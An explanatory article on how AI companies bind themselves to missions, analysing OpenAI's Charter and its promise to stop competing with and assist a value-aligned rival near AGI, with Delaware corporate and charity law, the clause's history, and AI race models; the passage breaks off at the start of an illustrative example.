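# Mission-bound charters in AI companies and the promise to stop competing and assist a rival

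## What binds a company to a mission

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018 in which it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Commentators call the promise the assist clause, "merge and assist" or "stop and assist".

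Companies seldom promise to help a competitor, but OpenAI's promise is easier to understand because it began as a charity. In a letter to the attorney general of California, OpenAI (2025) said that its founders set up a nonprofit in 2015, under the section of US tax law that covers public charities, because they thought a charity could best pursue their mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Today a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Other AI companies, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, have also tied their business to a stated mission at some point.

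How strongly a charter binds a company depends on who can change it and who can sue when the company ignores it. The right to bring a particular claim in court is called standing. If nobody has standing to enforce the mission, it depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the company.

### Four instruments

A mission can appear in a published statement of principles, the legal purpose of a nonprofit, the certificate of incorporation of a for-profit company, or a contract with an investor or partner. The table shows the usual legal position in Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large US companies are incorporated.

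| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue on it |
|---|---|---|
| Published statement of principles | The company, whenever it likes | Normally nobody, on the statement alone |
| Nonprofit's legal purpose | The governing board by majority vote, unless the certificate sets a higher bar | Normally the state attorney general |
| For-profit's certificate of incorporation | The board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock, acting together | Stockholders, subject to minimum holdings in some cases |
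| Contract with an investor or partner | The parties, by agreement | The parties |

OpenAI's Charter belongs in the first row. Its name is misleading because US lawyers also use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, which a company files with a state in order to exist and which limits what it may lawfully do. OpenAI's Charter is a statement on a website and has no such force. It may still serve as evidence in a dispute about something else, such as what a donor was led to expect, but a reader who merely relied on it has no obvious legal claim.

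Contracts bind a company more firmly but more narrowly. A partner can sue to enforce a term it bargained for, but it can also agree to drop the term, often without the public hearing of either. Some signed agreements are not binding at all. OpenAI described its 2025 memorandum of understanding with Microsoft as non-binding. A public authority can also bargain for commitments. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured 20 concessions, which are set out in a memorandum with one and a formal statement by the other.

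The assist clause leaves its specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so carrying it out would in practice mean moving from the first row of the table to the last. Until OpenAI signs such an agreement, a rival laboratory that thinks it qualifies for help has no contract to sue on.

### Fiduciary duty and the deference of courts

Directors decide how a company carries out its mission, and they have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's public guide, divides the duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's best interests and keeping personal interests out of its decisions. Care means reading the material information critically before deciding.

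According to the guide, directors' duty of loyalty begins with making sure that the corporation acts consistently with its certificate. This gives a purpose written in the certificate legal weight. Most certificates, however, permit any lawful business and give directors no particular mission to be loyal to.

OpenAI declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The ethical meaning is clear enough, but the sentence doesn't specify who could enforce the duty in court on humanity's behalf. Without such a claimant, a fiduciary duty is hard to distinguish from a good intention.

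A claimant with standing must still overcome the business judgment rule. Delaware courts presume that directors decided properly, and will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the board acted with due care and in good faith and a majority of its members had no conflicting interest. According to the Open Casebook's chapter on *Aronson v. Lewis*, the leading case, stockholders must rebut this presumption with some evidence that the board was uninformed, acted in bad faith or was serving something other than the corporation's interests. A breach of care usually requires gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. A company's certificate of incorporation may also free directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but never for breaches of loyalty.

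Courts defer to a board's decisions, even bad ones, but that deference does not cover a failure to decide. In litigation over the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of the executive Michael Ovitz, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, said that liability for breach of care is rare and that it was hesitant to second-guess an independent board. It still found a real question of personal liability, because the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had exercised no business judgment at all.

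The rule gives mission-minded directors discretion, but in an ordinary company that discretion is limited. *The Delaware Way* describes directors as free to choose how the corporation seeks profit, while their duty of loyalty requires them to consider which lawful and ethical course is best for stockholders. A board can present funding safety research as good for the business in the long run, but it would find that argument harder to make if it handed its researchers to a competitor and admitted that stockholders would be poorer for it.

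### Charities and the attorney general

A charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too vaguely defined to police it. English law therefore treated the Crown, acting through its attorney general, as the guardian of charities, and American states inherited this arrangement, as Brody recounts in an *Indiana Law Journal* article on charity enforcement.

A Delaware case about Howard Hughes's medical research institute shows the reasoning most clearly. Hughes founded the institute in 1953, made himself its sole trustee, and died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two years later, the institute's executive committee purported to rewrite its certificate, abolishing the office of trustee and taking over the trustee's powers. The state attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued jointly. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979),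 Chancellor Marvel dismissed the administrator from the suit. He held that neither a donor who has given away all interest in a fund nor the donor's heirs have standing to sue over its use, and that only the attorney general could enforce the charity's purpose. If any member of the public who might benefit could sue, trustees would face endless litigation from people who could not show that they personally would ever receive anything.

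Delaware judges still apply this old rule. In April 2026, Wright, a Chancery magistrate, relied on Marvel's opinion in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), a dispute over a family foundation whose only director had died. Wright also noted the attorney general's long-standing duty to protect the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and for holding charities to their articles of incorporation. Section 12591 bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust of property unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

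The attorney general's role matters all the more because a nonprofit's board can change its own charter. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* provisions let the governing body of a nonstock corporation amend the certificate by a majority vote of all the body's members, with no outside vote unless the certificate requires one. Anyone who thinks a charity's board has voted away its purpose must therefore usually persuade the attorney general to act. Brody observes that few state attorneys general have the money or the inclination to enforce charity law aggressively.

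### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A company that wants both investors and a mission can become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must balance its investors' interests with its mission. The rules below come from the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter as of August 2026.

The company names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. This definition is broad enough to include a mission about AGI.

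Directors must then run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The code does not rank or weight these interests, so a board can give the mission little or much weight without obviously breaking the rule.

The same section also limits this duty. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is harmed by what the company does. The law deems directors to have met their duties to stockholders and the corporation in a balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this provision the safe harbour. Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the certificate provides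 otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity. If the certificate also contains the common clause that exempts directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, a plaintiff might win a court order but is unlikely to win damages from the directors.

Plaintiffs can sue over the balance only if they together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a private company valued at $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock, a thousand times what they would need if the company were listed.

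Delaware's reporting requirements are light. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about its results, and its own assessment of them. It need not publish the statement or have anyone check it, although the certificate or bylaws can require both. Many other states require more, including public annual reports and outside evaluation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020).

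The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Before the act, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or amend its public benefit, or to merge into a company without the same commitment. The act lowered both thresholds to a majority, so older accounts that still give two-thirds are out of date. Amendments now follow the general rule, under which the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. A revision of that rule effective on August 1, 2026 concerns numbers of authorised shares and does not change this vote.

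Founders can strengthen a company's commitment to its mission by requiring a higher vote in the certificate, say 80%, to drop the public benefit. Only the same higher vote can then remove that requirement. Stockholders also cannot start an amendment themselves, according to the Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, so a majority that wants to drop the benefit must first persuade the board or elect a new one. The certificate's voting provisions and the identity of those who hold the votes are therefore a much better guide to how durable a mission is than PBC status alone.

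### An example: the board that will not wait

Suppose a private Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) names the safe development of AI as its public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its safety staff ask for a six-month delay to a finished product because it could help criminals break into hospital networks. The finance staff estimate the delay would cost $400 million. The seven directors own stock but have no other stake in the launch. They read both reports, question an outside expert, and vote five to two to release on schedule.

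Neither the safety staff nor the hospitals can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests, although the directors were supposed to weigh theirs. A hospital that suffers a break-in may have a separate, ordinary claim for its losses. The attorney general's charity powers do not extend to a for-profit company as such, and the "public benefit corporations" mentioned in California's statute are a type of nonprofit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must hold enough shares. One with 1.2% cannot file alone but can file with another who holds 0.9%.

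If the pair sue on the company's behalf, which lawyers call a derivative suit, they must first ask the board to bring the claim itself or show why asking would be futile. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder's suit on behalf of Facebook for failing to do either. They then have to defeat the safe harbour by pleading facts that show one of the following:

- the directors were uninformed, for instance because management kept the safety report from them;
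- directors had a conflict beyond their shares, such as a stake in the product's distributor;
- no sensible person could have approved the launch.

On the facts given they would very probably lose. The board heard the warning, and five people of ordinary judgment preferred the money.

A recent decision supports the same conclusion. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal. Stockholders sued, alleging that the special committee which evaluated the deal had breached its duties. On July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Court of Chancery held that PBC directors selling control, unlike directors of ordinary companies, have no duty to get the highest price, and it dismissed every claim under the safe harbour, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Morrison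 Foerster (2026) describe it as the first Chancery ruling on the balancing duty in a change of control. The judge left open whether courts should look harder at how a PBC's board balanced competing interests in such a sale, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". According to Akerman, he also stressed that the plaintiffs had not used their right to inspect the company's books before suing. Our two stockholders would do well to inspect the books first, since minutes showing that nobody had opened the safety report would help them more than any argument about the mission.

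If the board instead votes to delay, loses the $400 million, and is sued by an investor with a 3% stake, the same safe harbour protects the directors. It would probably also protect a board that chose, after proper study and without conflicts, to help a rival for the sake of the mission. It would equally protect a board that refused. The PBC form permits directors to put a mission ahead of profit but does not require them to.

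A charity with a controlling stake could hold the company to its mission. It meets the 2% threshold and can replace directors who neglect the mission, and its own board answers to the attorney general for how it uses that power. OpenAI has this structure. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the attorneys general oversee how the nonprofit exercises its control and whether the company complies with the 20 concessions.

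## The OpenAI Charter and its assist clause

OpenAI wrote its Charter while it was short of money and losing one of its founders. According to OpenAI's timeline, its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. That summer they and Elon Musk, then co-chair, agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, but they fell out over who would control it. In January 2018 Musk told them OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into his car company, Tesla, and in February he resigned as co-chair. Musk and OpenAI have since fought over these events in court, and the timeline gives only OpenAI's account.

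Some of the Charter's ideas, though not the idea of helping a rival, appear in an email that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk on January 31, 2018, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and should refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

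On April 2, Sam Altman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of the Charter, said OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The assist clause in the draft differs from the published one only in trivial points of style. But OpenAI later dropped the word "creative" from the definition of AGI, which in the draft covered only "economically-valuable creative work". This changed what a rival would have to be close to building for the clause to apply. A system that beat people at writing and design but not at bookkeeping might have met the draft definition but not the published one.

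OpenAI does not say who wrote the Charter, only that the document reflects two years of refining its strategy, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The assist clause may have originated with Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that notes Amodei took at OpenAI show he advocated for a "merge and assist" clause. The notes are his own record, and he may have argued for the clause without drafting it.

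### Four headings and one mission

The Charter fits on a page. After stating its mission, OpenAI groups its commitments under four headings:

- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI will use any influence it has over AGI for the benefit of all, avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.
- Long-term safety: OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt it. The assist clause comes under this heading.
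- Technical leadership: OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.
- Cooperative orientation: OpenAI will work with other research and policy institutions. It expects to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grow, but to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

OpenAI's promise to help a competitor is consistent with its mission because the mission doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself. In its mission statement, OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" to do so. A board that stopped competing to help a suitable rival could therefore claim to have fulfilled the mission.

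The same sentence explains why OpenAI promised to assist a rival as well as stop competing. If OpenAI only withdrew and a rival then built safe AGI alone, it would be hard to say that OpenAI's work had aided anyone, unless the withdrawal gave the rival time to be careful.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI explains just before the promise that it fears the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". This reason is the best guide to the clause where its wording is unclear.

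Because a project must be "value-aligned", being ahead is not enough to earn OpenAI's help. This condition addressed a worry that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Tesla, had raised in January 2018. He warned Musk that a laboratory that could not compete but kept publishing might end up helping Google "for free", and Musk forwarded the warning to OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI did not say which values count, though its own commitments on shared benefits and concentrated power are the obvious candidates. A laboratory that planned to reserve AGI for one government would presumably not qualify. A principled laboratory inside an ordinary company is a harder case, because OpenAI wrote "project" without saying whether to judge the researchers or their owner.

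The term "safety-conscious" excludes a project with generous aims and reckless methods. It describes an attitude, so a project might qualify by taking the dangers seriously even if its safeguards turned out to be weak. The Charter does not require the rival to be more careful than OpenAI, so under its wording OpenAI could not justify continuing to compete by saying it would do the work more safely. But OpenAI also decides whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it could lose much of its business by deciding that a competitor qualifies. The Charter does not provide for an outside party to make that decision.

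Deciding whether a rival "comes close" requires a forecast. OpenAI gives the example of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but does not say whose estimate counts. It also cannot see a rival's unpublished work unless the rival cooperates. Suppose OpenAI asks three forecasters, who put the rival's chance at 35%, 55% and 60%. The median forecast, 55%, is better than even, but the average, 50%, is not. The forecasters would also have to agree on what "most economically valuable work" covers for their numbers to be comparable. In 2026, people publicly disputed whether any rival had come close enough.

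"Before we do" has two possible meanings, and OpenAI would again choose between them. Suppose OpenAI's own chance of building AGI within two years passes 50% in January, a rival's chance passes 50% in March, and the rival then pulls ahead. If the phrase means "before we come close", OpenAI came close first and has no duty to assist the rival. If it means "before we build AGI", OpenAI must stop competing and assist. The charter's stated fear of a race favours the second meaning, since a race is clearest when two laboratories are almost level. The first meaning would release OpenAI from its promise whenever it was near the front itself.

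The clause also provides for only one rival. If two projects qualified at once, OpenAI would have to pick one, and helping that project would mean competing with the other.

OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's cooperation. It did not specify which kind of competition it would stop, and at the time it hardly needed to. A draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 described OpenAI as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". OpenAI now sells products to a very large number of customers, so it could stop racing to build AGI and still compete with the rival for sales. The concern about late-stage development supports reading the promise as covering only the race to build AGI. But product revenue pays for training, and the customers OpenAI wins are not paying the rival, which supports including sales as well. OpenAI also set no time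 limit, and did not say whether it could resume competing if the rival stalled, changed owners or became careless.

The promise to "start assisting" a rival commits OpenAI to giving some help but doesn't specify how much. The rival could refuse that help, perhaps because it suspects OpenAI's motives, or accept only part of it, such as chips but not staff. Nothing in the wording suggests that a refusal would free OpenAI to start competing again.

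The phrase "case-by-case agreements" leaves the specifics to negotiation between OpenAI and the rival. The commitment does not depend on reaching an agreement, although OpenAI could delay for a long time by haggling over terms. It is less clear when they would sign the agreement. OpenAI mentions a "triggering condition" as one of the specifics to work out, which suggests that they would sign first, perhaps years ahead, and that the agreement would take effect once its condition was met. If so, OpenAI could avoid ever having a definite trigger by never opening negotiations.

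OpenAI wrote that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The words "typical" and "might" mark this as an example, so one agreement could set the bar at 30% within five years and another at 90% within one. A forecast above or below 50% therefore does not settle whether OpenAI has broken its word. Whether a court would treat the wording as a contract is a separate question.

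The Charter also does not specify who within OpenAI would decide. According to the draft announcement of March 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled the company at that time, and only board members without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A vote to stop competing would clearly involve such a conflict.

### What assistance could consist of

The Charter has no list of acceptable forms of help. The table sets out four possibilities, from the least demanding to the most.

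| Form | What it costs OpenAI | What the rival must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Halting frontier training while still selling products | Its technical lead, and later its revenue as its models age | Nothing |
| Lending staff or computing power | Wages, and capacity it could have used or sold; some staff may never return | Outsiders seeing its code and plans, and dependence on a former competitor |
| Licensing models | Trade secrets it cannot take back | Conditions on use and security |
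| Merging | Its independence, and possibly its investors' returns | OpenAI's staff, debts and contracts, and probably shared control |

Halting frontier training, meaning the training of models more capable than any that exist, is the easiest option to arrange because it needs no negotiation. It is also the easiest to reverse if OpenAI has misjudged the rival. It appears to satisfy only the promise to stop competing. OpenAI could argue that halting also assists the rival, because a leader without a close pursuer has time for six months of testing. That argument holds only if no third laboratory is just behind, since otherwise the leader gains very little time from OpenAI's withdrawal.

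Computing power is easier to lend than people. OpenAI could let the rival use a data centre for a year and then take it back, whereas researchers can refuse to go, and some would resign rather than work for a company they had chosen not to join. But more computing power could make the rival faster without making it safer. An agreement could reserve the machines for safety testing, though the rival would then have to let OpenAI check how it used them.

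Licensing ranges from ordinary paid access, which would hardly count as assistance because any customer can buy it, to handing over a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. OpenAI cannot undo the transfer once the rival has a copy of the weights and has learned from them, so it would first want strong evidence about the rival's security and intentions.

OpenAI has treated a merger as one way to keep the promise, although the Charter does not use the word "merge". When it announced its for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI cited the Charter and said it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received reduced payouts or none. This is the best public evidence of what OpenAI thought the promise might require. The rival would also have to agree to the merger, and a laboratory two years from AGI might see little reason to share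 control with a competitor that was behind it.

A cautious board could first halt training when the rival seemed likely to qualify, then lend computing power once the two had signed an agreement, and discuss a merger only after seeing the rival's safety work from the inside.

### Staying at the cutting edge

Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Yet in the preceding section, it promises to stop competing in some circumstances.

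The simplest way to reconcile the two commitments is to apply them in sequence. OpenAI stays at the frontier until a qualifying project comes close to AGI, then stops competing and starts assisting that project. On this view, technical leadership even supports the assist clause, because a laboratory five years behind would have little help to offer.

OpenAI's reason for staying at the frontier still applies when the assist clause is triggered. If a laboratory must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, the worst time to leave is just before someone builds AGI. Whether this conflicts with the promise to assist depends on the form of assistance. Researchers who joined the rival's project, or the combined staff of a merged company, would still be working at the frontier. If OpenAI merely halted its training and went on selling last year's models, it would give up its technical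 leadership and gain no say in what the rival built. The two commitments therefore fit together best if OpenAI makes the larger sacrifice of merging with the rival or sending it researchers.

A more practical problem is that an organisation that pursues technical leadership for years before the trigger becomes steadily less likely to give it up, even though its commitments are consistent on paper. To stay at the cutting edge, OpenAI has to raise a great deal of money and hire people who expect their shares to be worth something, and each funding round adds people who would lose out if it stopped. Its progress may also push other laboratories to move faster, which would worsen the race it says it fears. And a company that stays at the frontier will nearly always be close to AGI when its rivals are, so on the narrower meaning of "before we do" it would almost never have to keep its promise.

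### How OpenAI has used the clause

From the start, OpenAI presented the Charter as governing its conduct, not only stating its hopes. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on April 18, 2018 that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He supplied the Charter with his testimony.

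In 2019, according to the draft announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives*, everyone who invested in or worked for OpenAI's new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The agreement would have made it harder for investors to complain if OpenAI later helped a rival at their expense, but it did not give the rival any right to that help.

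OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Hao also found that Brockman recited the Charter "like scripture", and that there was a gap between what the company professed in public and how it operated in private.

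OpenAI cited the assist clause again in its 2023 essay on planning for AGI, as one of three features that gave it the right incentives, along with a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit. It described the clause there as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which is softer than the Charter's wording. Someone who read only the essay might think OpenAI had offered to help with other laboratories' safety research, but in the Charter it had promised to stop competing with a rival and assist its whole project.

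The most detailed claims about how OpenAI used these promises to recruit staff come from twelve former employees. In April 2025 they asked a federal court for permission to file an amicus brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case, in support of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of them had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The twelve wanted to stop a plan, announced the previous December, for the nonprofit to give up control of the business and keep only a shareholding.

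The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that, according to the brief, executives had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was important to the mission. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* adds that recruiters used the structure to attract people worried about AI safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. These claims concern nonprofit control and the Charter as a whole, so they are weaker evidence that anyone joined because of the assist clause.

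The former employees argued that without nonprofit control, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to stop competing and start assisting. They reasoned that if a rival drew ahead, shareholders would have every reason to make the company race to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety. Their point about incentives is persuasive, but nonprofit control only reduces the problem, because a nonprofit board also depends on investors' money and on employees who own shares.

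Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a sworn declaration, calling the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" and arguing that it had placed no real check on OpenAI's growth. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor that might one day benefit from the assist clause. But he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. OpenAI did not answer his allegations directly, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

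The court did not consider the former employees' arguments. The judge refused to accept their brief because it contained factual assertions and did "not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" then before her, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI did not carry out the plan they opposed, and the nonprofit kept control when the company restructured in October 2025.

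## Why a company would promise to help a rival

The argument for the assist clause starts from OpenAI's fear of a late-stage race and has four steps:

1. Developers in a close race cut back on safety work.
2. They cut back less if there are fewer of them, or if each minds less about losing.
3. A safe AGI built by a suitable rival is nearly as good as one's own.
4. A laboratory that has fallen behind should therefore stop racing and help the leader.

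A race can hinder safety work in two ways. First, a company may move money and researchers from safety to faster development. Second, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, researchers get less time to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. This could happen even at a laboratory that protects its whole safety budget. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts both effects in a race for superintelligence, presumably between the United States and China.

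The third step is a value judgement, which OpenAI accepted in its mission statement. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman putting it more bluntly: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Investors in an ordinary company would usually reject this step, because their shares may be worth little if a rival wins.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the first two steps into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability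 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

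If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins. To overtake it, the second team must cut its safety below the leader's by the size of the leader's lead. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to its lead divided by the enmity, so the leader chooses that level. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

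The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which *µ* is 1.

| Race | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Removing a team lowers the risk, and halving enmity lowers it more. An assist clause could do both, since the laboratory stops competing, and one that is willing to help a rival cannot mind losing very much. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. However, they found that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins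 against many others.

OpenAI has to know how close a rival is before it can apply the assist clause's trigger, but the right-hand column shows that, in this model, teams that know where they stand take more risks than teams that know nothing.

The model also helps explain why OpenAI promised to assist a rival as well as stop competing with it. If three laboratories have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 and an enmity of 1, the leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is only 0.1. If the second laboratory withdraws, the third is still close behind, and the leader's safety rises only to 0.15. If the second also adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, the lead grows to 0.35, and the leader can use all of it for safety. However, teams in the model cannot choose to leave the race, so the model gives more support to the claim that withdrawing would help than to the claim that a team would withdraw.

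A later economic model similarly finds a higher risk with more competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that laboratories compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, while a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each laboratory therefore takes into account only part of the danger its speed creates. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so the differences between these figures are more informative than their levels. With three laboratories, a common speed limit would cut the risk to 6%, and removing one laboratory would achieve about a third of that reduction.

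There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers found no support for their predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

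In another exploratory analysis, of 338 players, people chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they fell behind. The second finding is fragile, because the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Also, a setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AGI catastrophe would hit everyone. If laboratories behave like these players, the one that is behind is the most likely to develop unsafely, which is another reason for it to be the one that stops competing.

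### Safety as a collective action problem

A year after the Charter, three OpenAI researchers examined why companies that all want safe AI might still fail to build it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. If one cuts safety work to move faster, the others have a reason to do the same. They may well finish in the same order as before, with more dangerous products.

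Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this mainly to regulation, legal liability and customers, which make unsafe products expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company can pay.

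They set out a company's choice as a sum. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the value of both companies being careful, *b* of being careful alone, *c* of cutting corners while the rival is careful, and *d* of both cutting corners. Suppose, for illustration, that these values are 10, 0, 8 and 3. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful too. If being careful alone were worth 2 instead of 0, that likelihood would only have to be above one in three. If cutting corners against a careful rival were worth 12, cutting corners would be the better choice however much the company trusted its rival.

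Cooperation therefore becomes easier as trust, *a* or *b* rises, and as *c* or *d* falls. When two companies are close, *c* is high because a small gain in speed can change who comes first. Askell and colleagues cite the assist clause as a step a company might take for this reason.

Their paper gives weaker support to the argument's last step. They warn that encouraging companies to cooperate is different from encouraging them to stop competing, since companies can agree on a minimum level of safety work and still compete in research. A company could keep competing while adopting all four of the paper's strategies, which OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists as communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency and incentives to meet standards.

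The assist clause makes most sense when this milder cooperation has failed or there is no time left for it. Companies that deal with each other for years can build trust and punish cheating. But if AI improves very quickly near the end of the race, they may have only one decision left to make, and a promise made beforehand becomes more valuable. Askell and colleagues also concede that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first. Companies that arrive later can sometimes do better by learning from the leader. The race might also have no finish line, in which case a laboratory would have no obvious moment to yield.

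### When yielding pays: an illustrative example

Suppose two laboratories are racing to build AGI, and the trailing one has a 40% chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if both keep racing and 10% if the trailing laboratory yields. The trailing laboratory values a catastrophe at 0, its own success at 1 and its rival's success at *v*. These numbers are illustrative.

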